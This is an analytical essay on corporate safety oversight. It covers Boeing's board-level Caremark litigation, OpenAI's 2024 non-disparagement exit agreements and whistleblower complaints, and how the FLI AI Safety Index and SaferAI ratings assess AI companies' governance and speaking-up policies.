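The shareholder suit focused on Boeing's directors. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and then to monitor the information it produces. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. According to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, the court in a later case treated food safety as "mission critical". For an aircraft manufacturer, the equivalent is the safety of its planes.

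Shareholders rarely win such cases. The judge who decided *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026). It is difficult partly because any claim for the harm belongs to the company, and the directors normally decide whether to pursue it. To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders must first show that the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, for instance because most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability.

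Pension funds from New York and Colorado cleared that hurdle after the 737 MAX crashes. Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, based her decision on the shareholders' allegations and the company documents behind them (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the aircraft's development to its grounding in 2019. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

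Zurn held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first and the second (The D&O Diary, 2021). The law firm Weil (2021) noted the court's view that if the documents Boeing handed over contained nothing to clear the board on a point, it was reasonable to infer that no such evidence existed.

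The parties settled later in 2021, so the court never decided whether the directors had breached their duty. The settlement required that Boeing itself be paid $237.5 million. It also committed the company to having a board committee on aerospace safety, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chief executive and chair.

This gives investors a good reason to ask which committee oversees safety, how often it meets, and whether the head of safety can reach it without going through the chief executive. Some of the answers are public, because New York Stock Exchange rules require companies to publish the charters of their main committees. None of Boeing's committee charters covered aircraft safety, so an investor could have noticed the gap before either crash without access to employees.

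### The second suit and the limits of board reporting

In January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at a Boeing factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the result. In the audit that followed, the FAA identified 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached a 2021 agreement requiring it to strengthen its compliance programme.

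Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued Boeing's directors, arguing that a new failure after earlier misconduct and reform should bring stiffer liability. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) calls this a "repeat offender" theory. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026.

The board now discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders had obtained the board's papers and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the warnings in them. Zurn agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She thought treating so many routine reports as proof of wrongdoing would penalise the board for doing what the law requires.

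The legal test was also very demanding, because shareholders had to show that directors had acted in bad faith by knowingly failing to do their job. Even gross negligence would not have been enough. Managers had told the board in 2023 that efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying production steps as complete had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not regard this as a red flag, because managers were still working on the problem.

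Evidence of retaliation had little effect on the ruling. Zurn set aside several whistleblowers' accounts because the shareholders had not alleged that the board knew about them. The board did know of allegations that managers had retaliated against certification staff, but the shareholders had not connected these to the missing bolts. It makes sense for a court to require that connection when deciding who should pay for a particular accident, but an investor judging the company's culture should take the allegations seriously even without it.

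Boeing had a complete set of written procedures and its directors regularly received safety reports, but the board's papers show that even a well-informed board may learn little about whether employees trust the system. In August 2022, the board's safety committee received the results of a new survey of certification staff, a clear improvement on earlier years, when no committee was responsible for the subject. In December 2023, managers told the committee that Speak Up, the company's reporting channel, had received fewer reports than in 2022. The FAA's expert panel, which was interviewing employees in the same period, found that many of them distrusted the channel and preferred to avoid it, so the committee could have been wrong to take the decline as a sign of fewer problems.

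The 2026 decision appears to narrow directors' liability, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Nelles, Traps and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that companies benefit from clear committee mandates and detailed records of how they follow up problems. Their law firm defended Boeing, but they are probably right on this point. Companies therefore have a legal reason to produce such records whether or not their employees feel safe to speak. An investor can treat a missing reporting line as a serious warning, but having one is much weaker evidence of a good safety culture.

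Shareholders may have more success suing over what a company tells them about safety. Federal claims that Boeing had misled investors survived motions to dismiss in 2024, and one of those cases was still pending when Zurn ruled.

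## OpenAI in 2024: exit agreements and the treatment of critics

In the years before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The contracts, covering letters and some of the emails have since become public, so this part of the case is unusually well documented for an AI developer. Other allegations from around the same time, including one about a dismissal, depend much more on the accounts of the people involved.

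### What the exit papers required

On 17 May, the news site Vox reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

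A second report in Vox, five days later, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI's separation letter gave people 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that this applied to everyone.

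Companies often pay departing staff for their silence, usually with severance. OpenAI's exit agreement offered employees only equity they already held. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back that equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Why the threat had force

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. Employers usually grant it in stages, and each portion "vests", or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. Employees think of vested equity as pay they have already received. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's earnings, because people accept a lower salary in the hope that the shares will become valuable.

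OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell their vested equity on the stock market and usually had to wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company. This gave OpenAI a second way to apply pressure. When one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and wrote instead that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

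A threat that is unlikely to be carried out can still work when the sums are large. Suppose an engineer had $2 million in vested equity and saw only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel it. Refusing to sign would mean an expected loss of $200,000 for the right to make a criticism that might change nothing. Most people signed, according to Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused and said he had probably given up a huge sum.

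OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but it is little evidence of the threat's effect, because a company has no need to carry out a threat if people comply. An investor who had asked how many people had lost their equity would have been told "none" and might have been reassured.

### What the executives said they knew

On 18 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the clause on cancelling equity and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

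The documents that Vox obtained make these statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held OpenAI's equity. These contained the same deadline, let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon said OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused.

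Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers but not that he had read every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Todor Markov, a researcher, was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). In a sworn statement quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that the episode had led him to believe Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew. Markov inferred this from events that were already public, and the court did not test his claim because the judge declined to accept the former employees' brief.

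The clause raises concerns about OpenAI's culture whether or not Altman knew about it. If he knew, he accepted a threat against critics. If he did not, the company made this threat to departing staff for years without its chief executive finding out, which suggests that bad news did not reliably reach senior management.

### The release of former staff

OpenAI changed course within a week of the first report. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had confirmed it was releasing "a majority" of past employees from these clauses. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* explained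 that the exception was for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

This went much further than Altman's first apology, and former employees no longer had to rely on a verbal assurance. But "a majority" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, and outsiders had no list of who was still bound. OpenAI had also made the change under intense publicity. By Kwon's account, his team had already known about the clause for a month, so an assessor would want to know what the team had done in that time.

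### Jan Leike's resignation and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Jan Leike was one of two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He and the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left in the week of the first Vox report. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". A few days later he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team.

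Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his criticism with some caution, but an auditor could check part of it. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised the superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The company's records would show how much the team received, and would be better evidence than Leike's disappointment or Altman's goodwill.

Anonymous employees made a related charge that July, telling the Washington Post that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. Grassley (2024), a US senator who has long worked on whistleblower protection, cited their accounts in a letter to Altman. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

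OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, in April 2024 on the grounds that he had leaked information. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had earlier sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that the company had reprimanded him for it. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning.

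OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, had not led to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security. Both sides agree that he raised a concern and later lost his job, but they disagree about whether he was dismissed for raising it. The document he shared would help to settle this. It would help even more to know whether other employees who had shared similar material, but had not criticised the company, kept their jobs. If they did, his account would look much stronger. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, an explanation they dispute.

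### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, whistleblowers took a complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investor protection law. Their lawyers relied partly on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, according to Whistleblower Network News. The rule prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC directly about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one.

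The SEC does not have to show that anyone kept quiet. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it penalised KBR, an engineering contractor, for a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission. The agency did not know of anyone the form had stopped from contacting it. It has also applied the rule to private companies, so OpenAI could not use its unlisted status as a defence.

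The rule protects reports about violations of securities law, not reports about dangerous technology in general. An OpenAI employee who thought a model was unsafe would have to connect the danger to something like a false statement to investors. The Supreme Court has also held that the same law's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only inside their company, so an employee who tries the internal channel first may be less protected than one who goes straight to the SEC.

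According to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*, the whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Reuters' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Call for SEC Investigation* reports that they asked the agency to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to demand every contract with a non-disclosure clause, including those with investors.

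OpenAI's spokesperson replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The reply did not address the charge that the earlier agreements had been illegal. The SEC would not tell Reuters whether it had received a complaint, and no outcome appears to be public. The agency can close an inquiry without announcing it, so the lack of a public outcome does not clear OpenAI.

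Grassley asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements and for the number of employees who had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023. The second request was clever, although an answer of zero, like any absence of recorded concerns, could have meant either that employees had no concerns or that they had not raised them.

### What critics asked for and what OpenAI's policy offers

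On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. In response, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

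OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. The table compares the letter's four requests with what the company now offers.

| Request in the letter | OpenAI's position since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no use of vested pay to punish it | OpenAI removed such clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024, but did not release people from mutual agreements |
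| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Staff can use an anonymous line run by the company's compliance team, which may pass concerns to a board committee. They can go to regulators without telling OpenAI. The policy names no independent expert body |
| Freedom to raise concerns publicly, provided that trade secrets stay protected | The policy does not generally protect public statements. An appendix describes limited exceptions under European Union law |
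| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | The policy offers no such protection |

Current and former staff still cannot disclose trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. OpenAI (2026) justifies this partly by the importance of its technology to US national security. The concern is reasonable, since a company cannot let each employee decide which of its secrets to publish. But a warning about a model may be hard to believe without technical details, and the company has a lot of influence over which details count as secret.

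The policy's treatment of safety disputes has improved. Under the first version, OpenAI (2024) sent objections about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for them, so a complaint that a launch was reckless could have gone to the people planning it. OpenAI (2026) now treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

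However, the deadlines in the policy apply to reports of misconduct. Someone who reports fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and usually an update within 30 days. Someone who raises a safety concern is promised a notice when the review ends, but there is no deadline for it, so the answer may come too late to affect an imminent model release.

The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exclusion, managers could not give a poor review to anyone who had raised an objection. But a hostile manager could easily use this one as an excuse for retaliation, so an assessor would need to compare the objector's reviews before and after the objection.

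In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind from any leading AI developer. Few competitors had published a policy to compare with it, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI as the only one of seven developers whose full policy was public. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no clear independence from the company's lawyers and executives, and no sign that the promises on retaliation were legally binding beyond existing law. It also found no commitment to report to the board, staff or the public on how the system was performing. Without such reports, outsiders who can read the policy still cannot tell whether anyone trusts it.

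### Why silence was poor evidence

When contracts silence former employees, having few public critics is weak evidence that an AI company is careful. Before May 2024, an outsider might have taken the small number of public critics among former OpenAI employees as a good sign. Suppose 100 people leave a careful company and 100 leave a careless one, and 10 of the first group and 40 of the second have serious worries about safety. If half of the worried people speak publicly, outsiders will hear from 5 critics of the careful company and 20 of the careless one. If contracts silence all but one in twenty of the worried people, outsiders should expect to hear from roughly two critics of the careless company and one or none of the careful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

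Nobody knows how many critics OpenAI's agreement silenced. Most people who leave a job say nothing about it in public, and some former employees may not have noticed the clause or received the agreement. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the silence was due to contracts, so they cannot treat it as evidence of satisfaction. Silence has been slightly better evidence since OpenAI released most former staff from the clause, although people may still keep quiet to protect their careers or because they are unsure what is confidential.

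### What an investor could have asked for

Vox reported that OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024. Anyone investing at that valuation could reasonably have asked for the standard exit agreement. A blank form contains no personal data or technical secrets, so the company would have had little reason to withhold it, and a refusal would have been a mild warning. In an afternoon, a lawyer could have found the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy clause and the threat to vested equity. Some investors may already have had some of this information, because buyers of private shares normally review the documents that govern them.

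An investor who read only the form would not have learned of the seven-day deadlines or the emails that pressed people to sign. That would have required the covering letters and records of how many people had asked for more time, how many had refused to sign, and what happened to them afterwards. Interviews with former employees would have been less useful, because the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed.

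Exit agreements are easy to compare across companies, and two lawyers will usually agree on whether one bans criticism. A harsh agreement is strong evidence that a company wants to control what its critics can say, but a mild one proves much less, as with Boeing's reporting lines. A company could show investors a mild standard form while negotiating harsher terms with the few people most likely to speak. An investor can make this riskier by asking for a written guarantee, as part of the deal, that nobody who left in the past five years was offered different terms, and could sue if the guarantee was false.

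## Two public ratings of AI companies and why they disagree

Few outsiders can demand an AI company's exit agreement or interview its staff, so many rely on public ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a wide range of evidence, including news reports about how they treat critics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scores companies only on their safety frameworks. The two ratings seem to disagree sharply about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SaferAI rates xAI's risk culture almost as highly as Anthropic's, but the index gives Anthropic a B for governance and xAI an F.

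### How the index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The Summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied.

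Seven outside experts, most of them academics, graded the evidence. Each reviewer covered the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. Anthropic came first with a C+.

The governance domain has four indicators. One of them, company structure, covers whether anything in a company's legal form protects safety from commercial pressure. Anthropic, for example, has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board. In 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public good. It gave up that status in May 2024 but was still claiming it in court a year later.

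Two more indicators measure how much of a company's whistleblowing policy the public can read and how good the policy is. The institute judges quality by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10, based on international standards, European Union law and the particular risks of AI. A company gets zero for any item on which the institute has no information.

The last indicator, reporting culture and track record, comes closest to measuring safety culture. It covers known whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disparagement agreements, leaders' reactions to dissent, leaks and safety-related departures. The institute's example of good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. Its evidence includes no such survey from any of the nine companies. If reviewers weighted the four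 indicators equally, this one would account for about 4% of a company's overall score.

Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai each received an F.

Much of the evidence on policies comes from the institute's survey, which has 16 questions on whistleblowing. They include the following.

| Subject | What the survey asks |
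|---|---|
| Scope | Which concerns the policy covers, such as breaches of the safety framework, pressure to compromise safety, or misleading statements to regulators |
| People | Whom the policy protects, whether former employees and contractors get less protection, and whether an honest mistake is protected |
| Channels | Who can receive reports, how the company protects anonymity, and when staff may go to regulators, journalists or campaign groups |
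| Investigation | Who is responsible, whether they need management's approval to investigate, what AI expertise they can call on, and how soon they must reply |
| Retaliation | Which forms the policy forbids, what penalties and remedies it sets out, and whether any contracts could deter people from disclosing safety concerns |

Almost all of these questions are about what the policy provides, not how many people have used it or what happened to them afterwards.

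### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI assessed the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Abu Dhabi's G42. The researchers derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

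The researchers ignored everything outside the frameworks, including separate whistleblowing policies, because counting it would have favored companies that publish much more than others. They generally scored a firm promise higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

Three of the criteria concern risk culture: leadership's tone, risk awareness among staff, and speaking up. The table gives the scores for Anthropic and xAI, with the passages each score is based on.

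| Criterion | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership's tone | 50%, for a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | 50%, for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security" and for warning that advanced models could help people build weapons |
| Risk awareness | 50%, for compulsory training in information security | 50%, for saying that it may survey employees about future developments in AI |
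| Speaking up | 90%, for anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a promise not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage public safety concerns | 75%, for protecting whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety |

xAI's score for risk awareness looks generous. A survey that a company may or may not carry out is hardly evidence that its staff think about risk, and Anthropic's security training is only slightly better. Most of the other companies wrote even less on the subject, and eight of the 12 scored 10% or lower.

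### Why Anthropic and xAI score alike in one rating and not in the other

If the three criteria count equally, Anthropic averages about 63% on risk culture and xAI about 58%. Equal weighting is a reasonable assumption because SaferAI uses it within two neighbouring groups of criteria, decision-making and advice to management. The choice of weights also makes little difference here, because the companies tied on two of the three criteria and would be at most 15 points apart under any weighting.

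Most of the apparent disagreement with the index comes from comparing a governance grade with a risk culture score. A governance grade covers much more, including who controls the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also has a broader score for risk governance, which is a fairer comparison. Anthropic gets 49% on that score and xAI gets 16%. The table shows both ratings for the five companies that appear in each.

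| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | SaferAI: speaking up | Index: governance | Index: whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 90% | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 25% | C | 5.4 |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | F | 1.0 |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | D+ | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | C− | 5.6 |

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second for overall governance in both ratings. The rankings of the other three companies differ, but five companies are too few to tell whether the ratings generally agree. The ratings clearly differ on speaking up at xAI, which did well in one and very badly in the other.

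The ratings disagree mostly because they used different sources. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for a promise in the company's framework. The institute looked for a published policy behind that promise and found none. It had only xAI's answers to an earlier survey, because the company did not return the 2026 one. SaferAI warns that companies may not do what their frameworks promise. It cites xAI, which had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation.

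The dates of the two ratings probably matter less. SaferAI scored xAI's framework of August 2025 and Anthropic's of May 2025, so its score doesn't reflect Anthropic's February 2026 version, which dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally. The index's reviewers criticised that change, but mainly in their comments on safety frameworks, and Anthropic still came first for governance, which is a separate domain.

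### OpenAI's low score for speaking up

OpenAI's 25%, by contrast, is misleadingly low. SaferAI based the score on OpenAI's safety framework, which mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise that the company will not retaliate. OpenAI also has a detailed public policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute read that policy itself and gave it full marks for its ban on retaliation.

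Both scores fairly describe the documents behind them. But a company may have good reasons to put its promises to employees in an employment policy instead, where employees are more likely to look for them. A buyer would be mistaken to treat OpenAI's 25% or xAI's 75% as a measure of how the company treats dissent, because neither score includes any information about what happened to people who spoke up.

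### Meta's policy and its treatment of a critic

Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10 in the index, not far behind the leaders. The institute gave the policy full marks for the range of people it protects and the forms of retaliation it forbids. But the company received a D+ for governance. Reviewers wrote that its record was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and by other cases of suppressing dissent.

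Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), signed the agreement when she left in 2017. In 2025 she published *Careless People*, a critical memoir of her time there. Meta went to arbitration, and an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, she faces fines of $50,000 per breach. In 2026 her lawyer said he could not promote the book either.

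Meta said in 2025 that the book mixed old claims with false accusations about its executives, and that the company had dismissed Wynn-Williams for poor performance. She says the dismissal was retaliation for reporting harassment. Meta also said that she had accepted the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay anything under it. Like OpenAI's threat to cancel equity, the agreement could have silenced people even if Meta never collected any money.

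Meta can reasonably argue that a person who accepts a severance deal should keep to it, and the memoir is mostly about social media and politics rather than dangerous AI models. But the ruling concerned her contract and did not settle whether the book was accurate. Non-disparagement agreements can usually cover even true statements. An AI researcher at Meta thinking of criticising the company will probably take more notice of this case than of the policy.

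The policy score did contain a warning, because Meta got zero on whether its policy says that non-disparagement agreements cannot stop people from reporting safety concerns. The institute gives a zero when it has no information, so this does not prove that Meta lacks such an exception. Still, the item deserved far more attention than its weight allowed, since a score of 10 would have raised Meta's total only from 4.7 to 5.0. An investor would learn more from the answers to a few important questions than from the average of all 29.

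### How far the reviewers agree

Neither organisation has published a figure for how often its reviewers agreed. The usual test is to have two people score the same evidence separately and compare their scores before discussing them. At SaferAI, one researcher scored the governance criteria, then two colleagues reviewed the results, and they repeated this until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but reviewers who start from someone else's score may be reluctant to move far from it. SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check them.

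The index's reviewers may agree on the evidence and still give different grades, because each chooses their own weights. On the index's scale, an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. Suppose a company deserves a D for its structure, a C for publishing its policy, a B for the policy's quality and an F for its treatment of critics. A reviewer who weights these equally would give it 1.5, a D+. One who puts 70% of the weight on policy quality and 10% on each of the others would give it 2.4, a C+. One who puts the 70% on treatment of critics instead would give it 0.6, an F.

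The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but xAI's scores show that the reviewers disagreed. xAI's overall score was 0.65, from two Ds, a D− and three Fs, one of them for governance. The institute appears to round scores down to the next letter, since Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ even though a B− starts at 2.7. A D therefore means less than 1.3 and a D− less than 1.0. If every reviewer had given xAI zero in the three domains it failed, its overall score would have been below 0.6. So in at least one of those domains, some reviewers must have given an F and others a higher grade.

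Other results are hard to explain from the published evidence. Alibaba Cloud's whistleblowing policy scored 0.5 out of 10, lower than xAI's. The evidence on its record includes the 2021 dismissal of an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Alibaba Cloud still finished above xAI on governance. The reviewers may have penalised xAI for giving up its benefit corporation status, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they did.

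The two organisations also seem to have read Anthropic's promises differently. SaferAI credited the company with promising that complaints about the executive who oversees its safety framework could go to the board. The institute gave Anthropic zero on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. They read different documents, and the institute may have considered a route for complaints about one executive too narrow.

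### Answers that outsiders cannot check

The index depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, and the institute lists only the company's survey answers as the basis for its score. Google got 5.6 out of 10, slightly more than OpenAI, which has published its policy.

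One survey item shows how secrecy can help a company's score. It asks whether the company's policy protects people who go to outsiders, including journalists, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most favourable answer but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The institute could compare this answer with OpenAI's policy, and it gave the company 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure. It gave Google 10 out of 10 based only on Google's answers. Google's policy may be better on this point, but a company that lets outsiders check its answers should not be at a disadvantage.

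Companies that leave survey questions unanswered may score too low. DeepSeek scored zero on all 29 items, and so did Z.ai, which returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section. The institute found nothing to give them credit for, but both companies may have internal policies that nobody outside has seen. Raters could easily separate "no policy" from "no information", which would help investors decide what to ask for.

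SaferAI avoids this problem by sending no survey, but it cannot credit good practices that a company has not written into its framework.

Evidence about conduct has gaps too. Google's record in the index includes a British sales employee's claim of retaliation, which had nothing to do with AI and was dismissed by a judge. A very large employer will face more such claims than a small one even if it treats people equally well. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, the institute found no reported cases. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted it as a point in the companies' favour. The absence of reported cases deserves little credit, as does the silence of OpenAI's former staff.

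### Whose standards the ratings apply

Both ratings reward public documents, which may put some Chinese companies at a disadvantage. American developers often make voluntary public commitments, while Chinese ones deal more with regulators and official standards. To help its reviewers allow for this, the Future of Life Institute gave them a summary of the Chinese rules. It also told them that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, so a Chinese company has less reason to write a whistleblowing policy like those in Europe or America. One of the seven reviewers works in Beijing.

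Bias against China cannot fully explain why all three Chinese companies got very low governance grades, because Mistral and xAI did too. Chinese employees may also be less likely to take a complaint to the press, in which case the lack of reported cases would make their employers look better than they are. The net bias could therefore be for or against Chinese companies.

SaferAI's study includes no Chinese companies because none had published a framework. It includes Naver of South Korea, which scored 90% for giving its board the final decision on risk, tied for the highest score on that criterion. So a company from outside the United States and Europe can do well on at least some of the study's criteria.

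The raters have their own positions on AI policy. One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it can be done safely. This indicator affects a company's overall grade but not its governance grade, because it belongs to another domain. However, the evidence on Anthropic's reporting culture includes the company's support for a Californian AI safety law. Although the law protects whistleblowers, supporting it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats its own staff.

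SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped G42 write its framework, then ranked it third of the 12 overall and second on governance. G42 also tied with Anthropic for the highest score on speaking up. SaferAI disclosed its role, and G42's promises of anonymous reporting and annual outside audits may well deserve high marks. But SaferAI also developed the standards it applied, so a framework it helped write was unlikely to do badly.

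The two ratings are also not fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the part of the index that covers safety frameworks, although its own panel does the grading. An investor who sees both organisations criticise the same framework should not count the criticisms as two separate findings.

### Raising a score by rewriting a policy

Companies can raise many of these scores without changing how they treat anyone. OpenAI could copy the ban on retaliation from its existing policy into its safety framework, which would give employees no new protection. If that raised its score for speaking up from 25% to 90%, its average for risk culture would rise by about 22 points, assuming equal weights.

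The index's policy score is almost as easy to raise. Anthropic scored zero on both acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Two sentences promising to do both would raise its policy score by 0.8 points out of 10, more than twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Such promises are still useful, because an employee who has waited four months for an answer can point to a written deadline, and a company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment or, in some places, a penalty. Rewriting a framework can also lower a company's scores. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced several firm commitments with statements about what it "may" do, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered some of xAI's scores. A rating based on text is quite good at detecting weakened promises, but it cannot show whether a company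 is keeping them.

Raters could make their scores harder to game by giving part of the credit when a company makes a promise and the rest a year later, once the company has shown that it kept the promise. If the promise was to answer reports by a deadline, the evidence could be the share answered on time. A company could still lie about that figure, but lying would be much riskier than adding a sentence to a policy.

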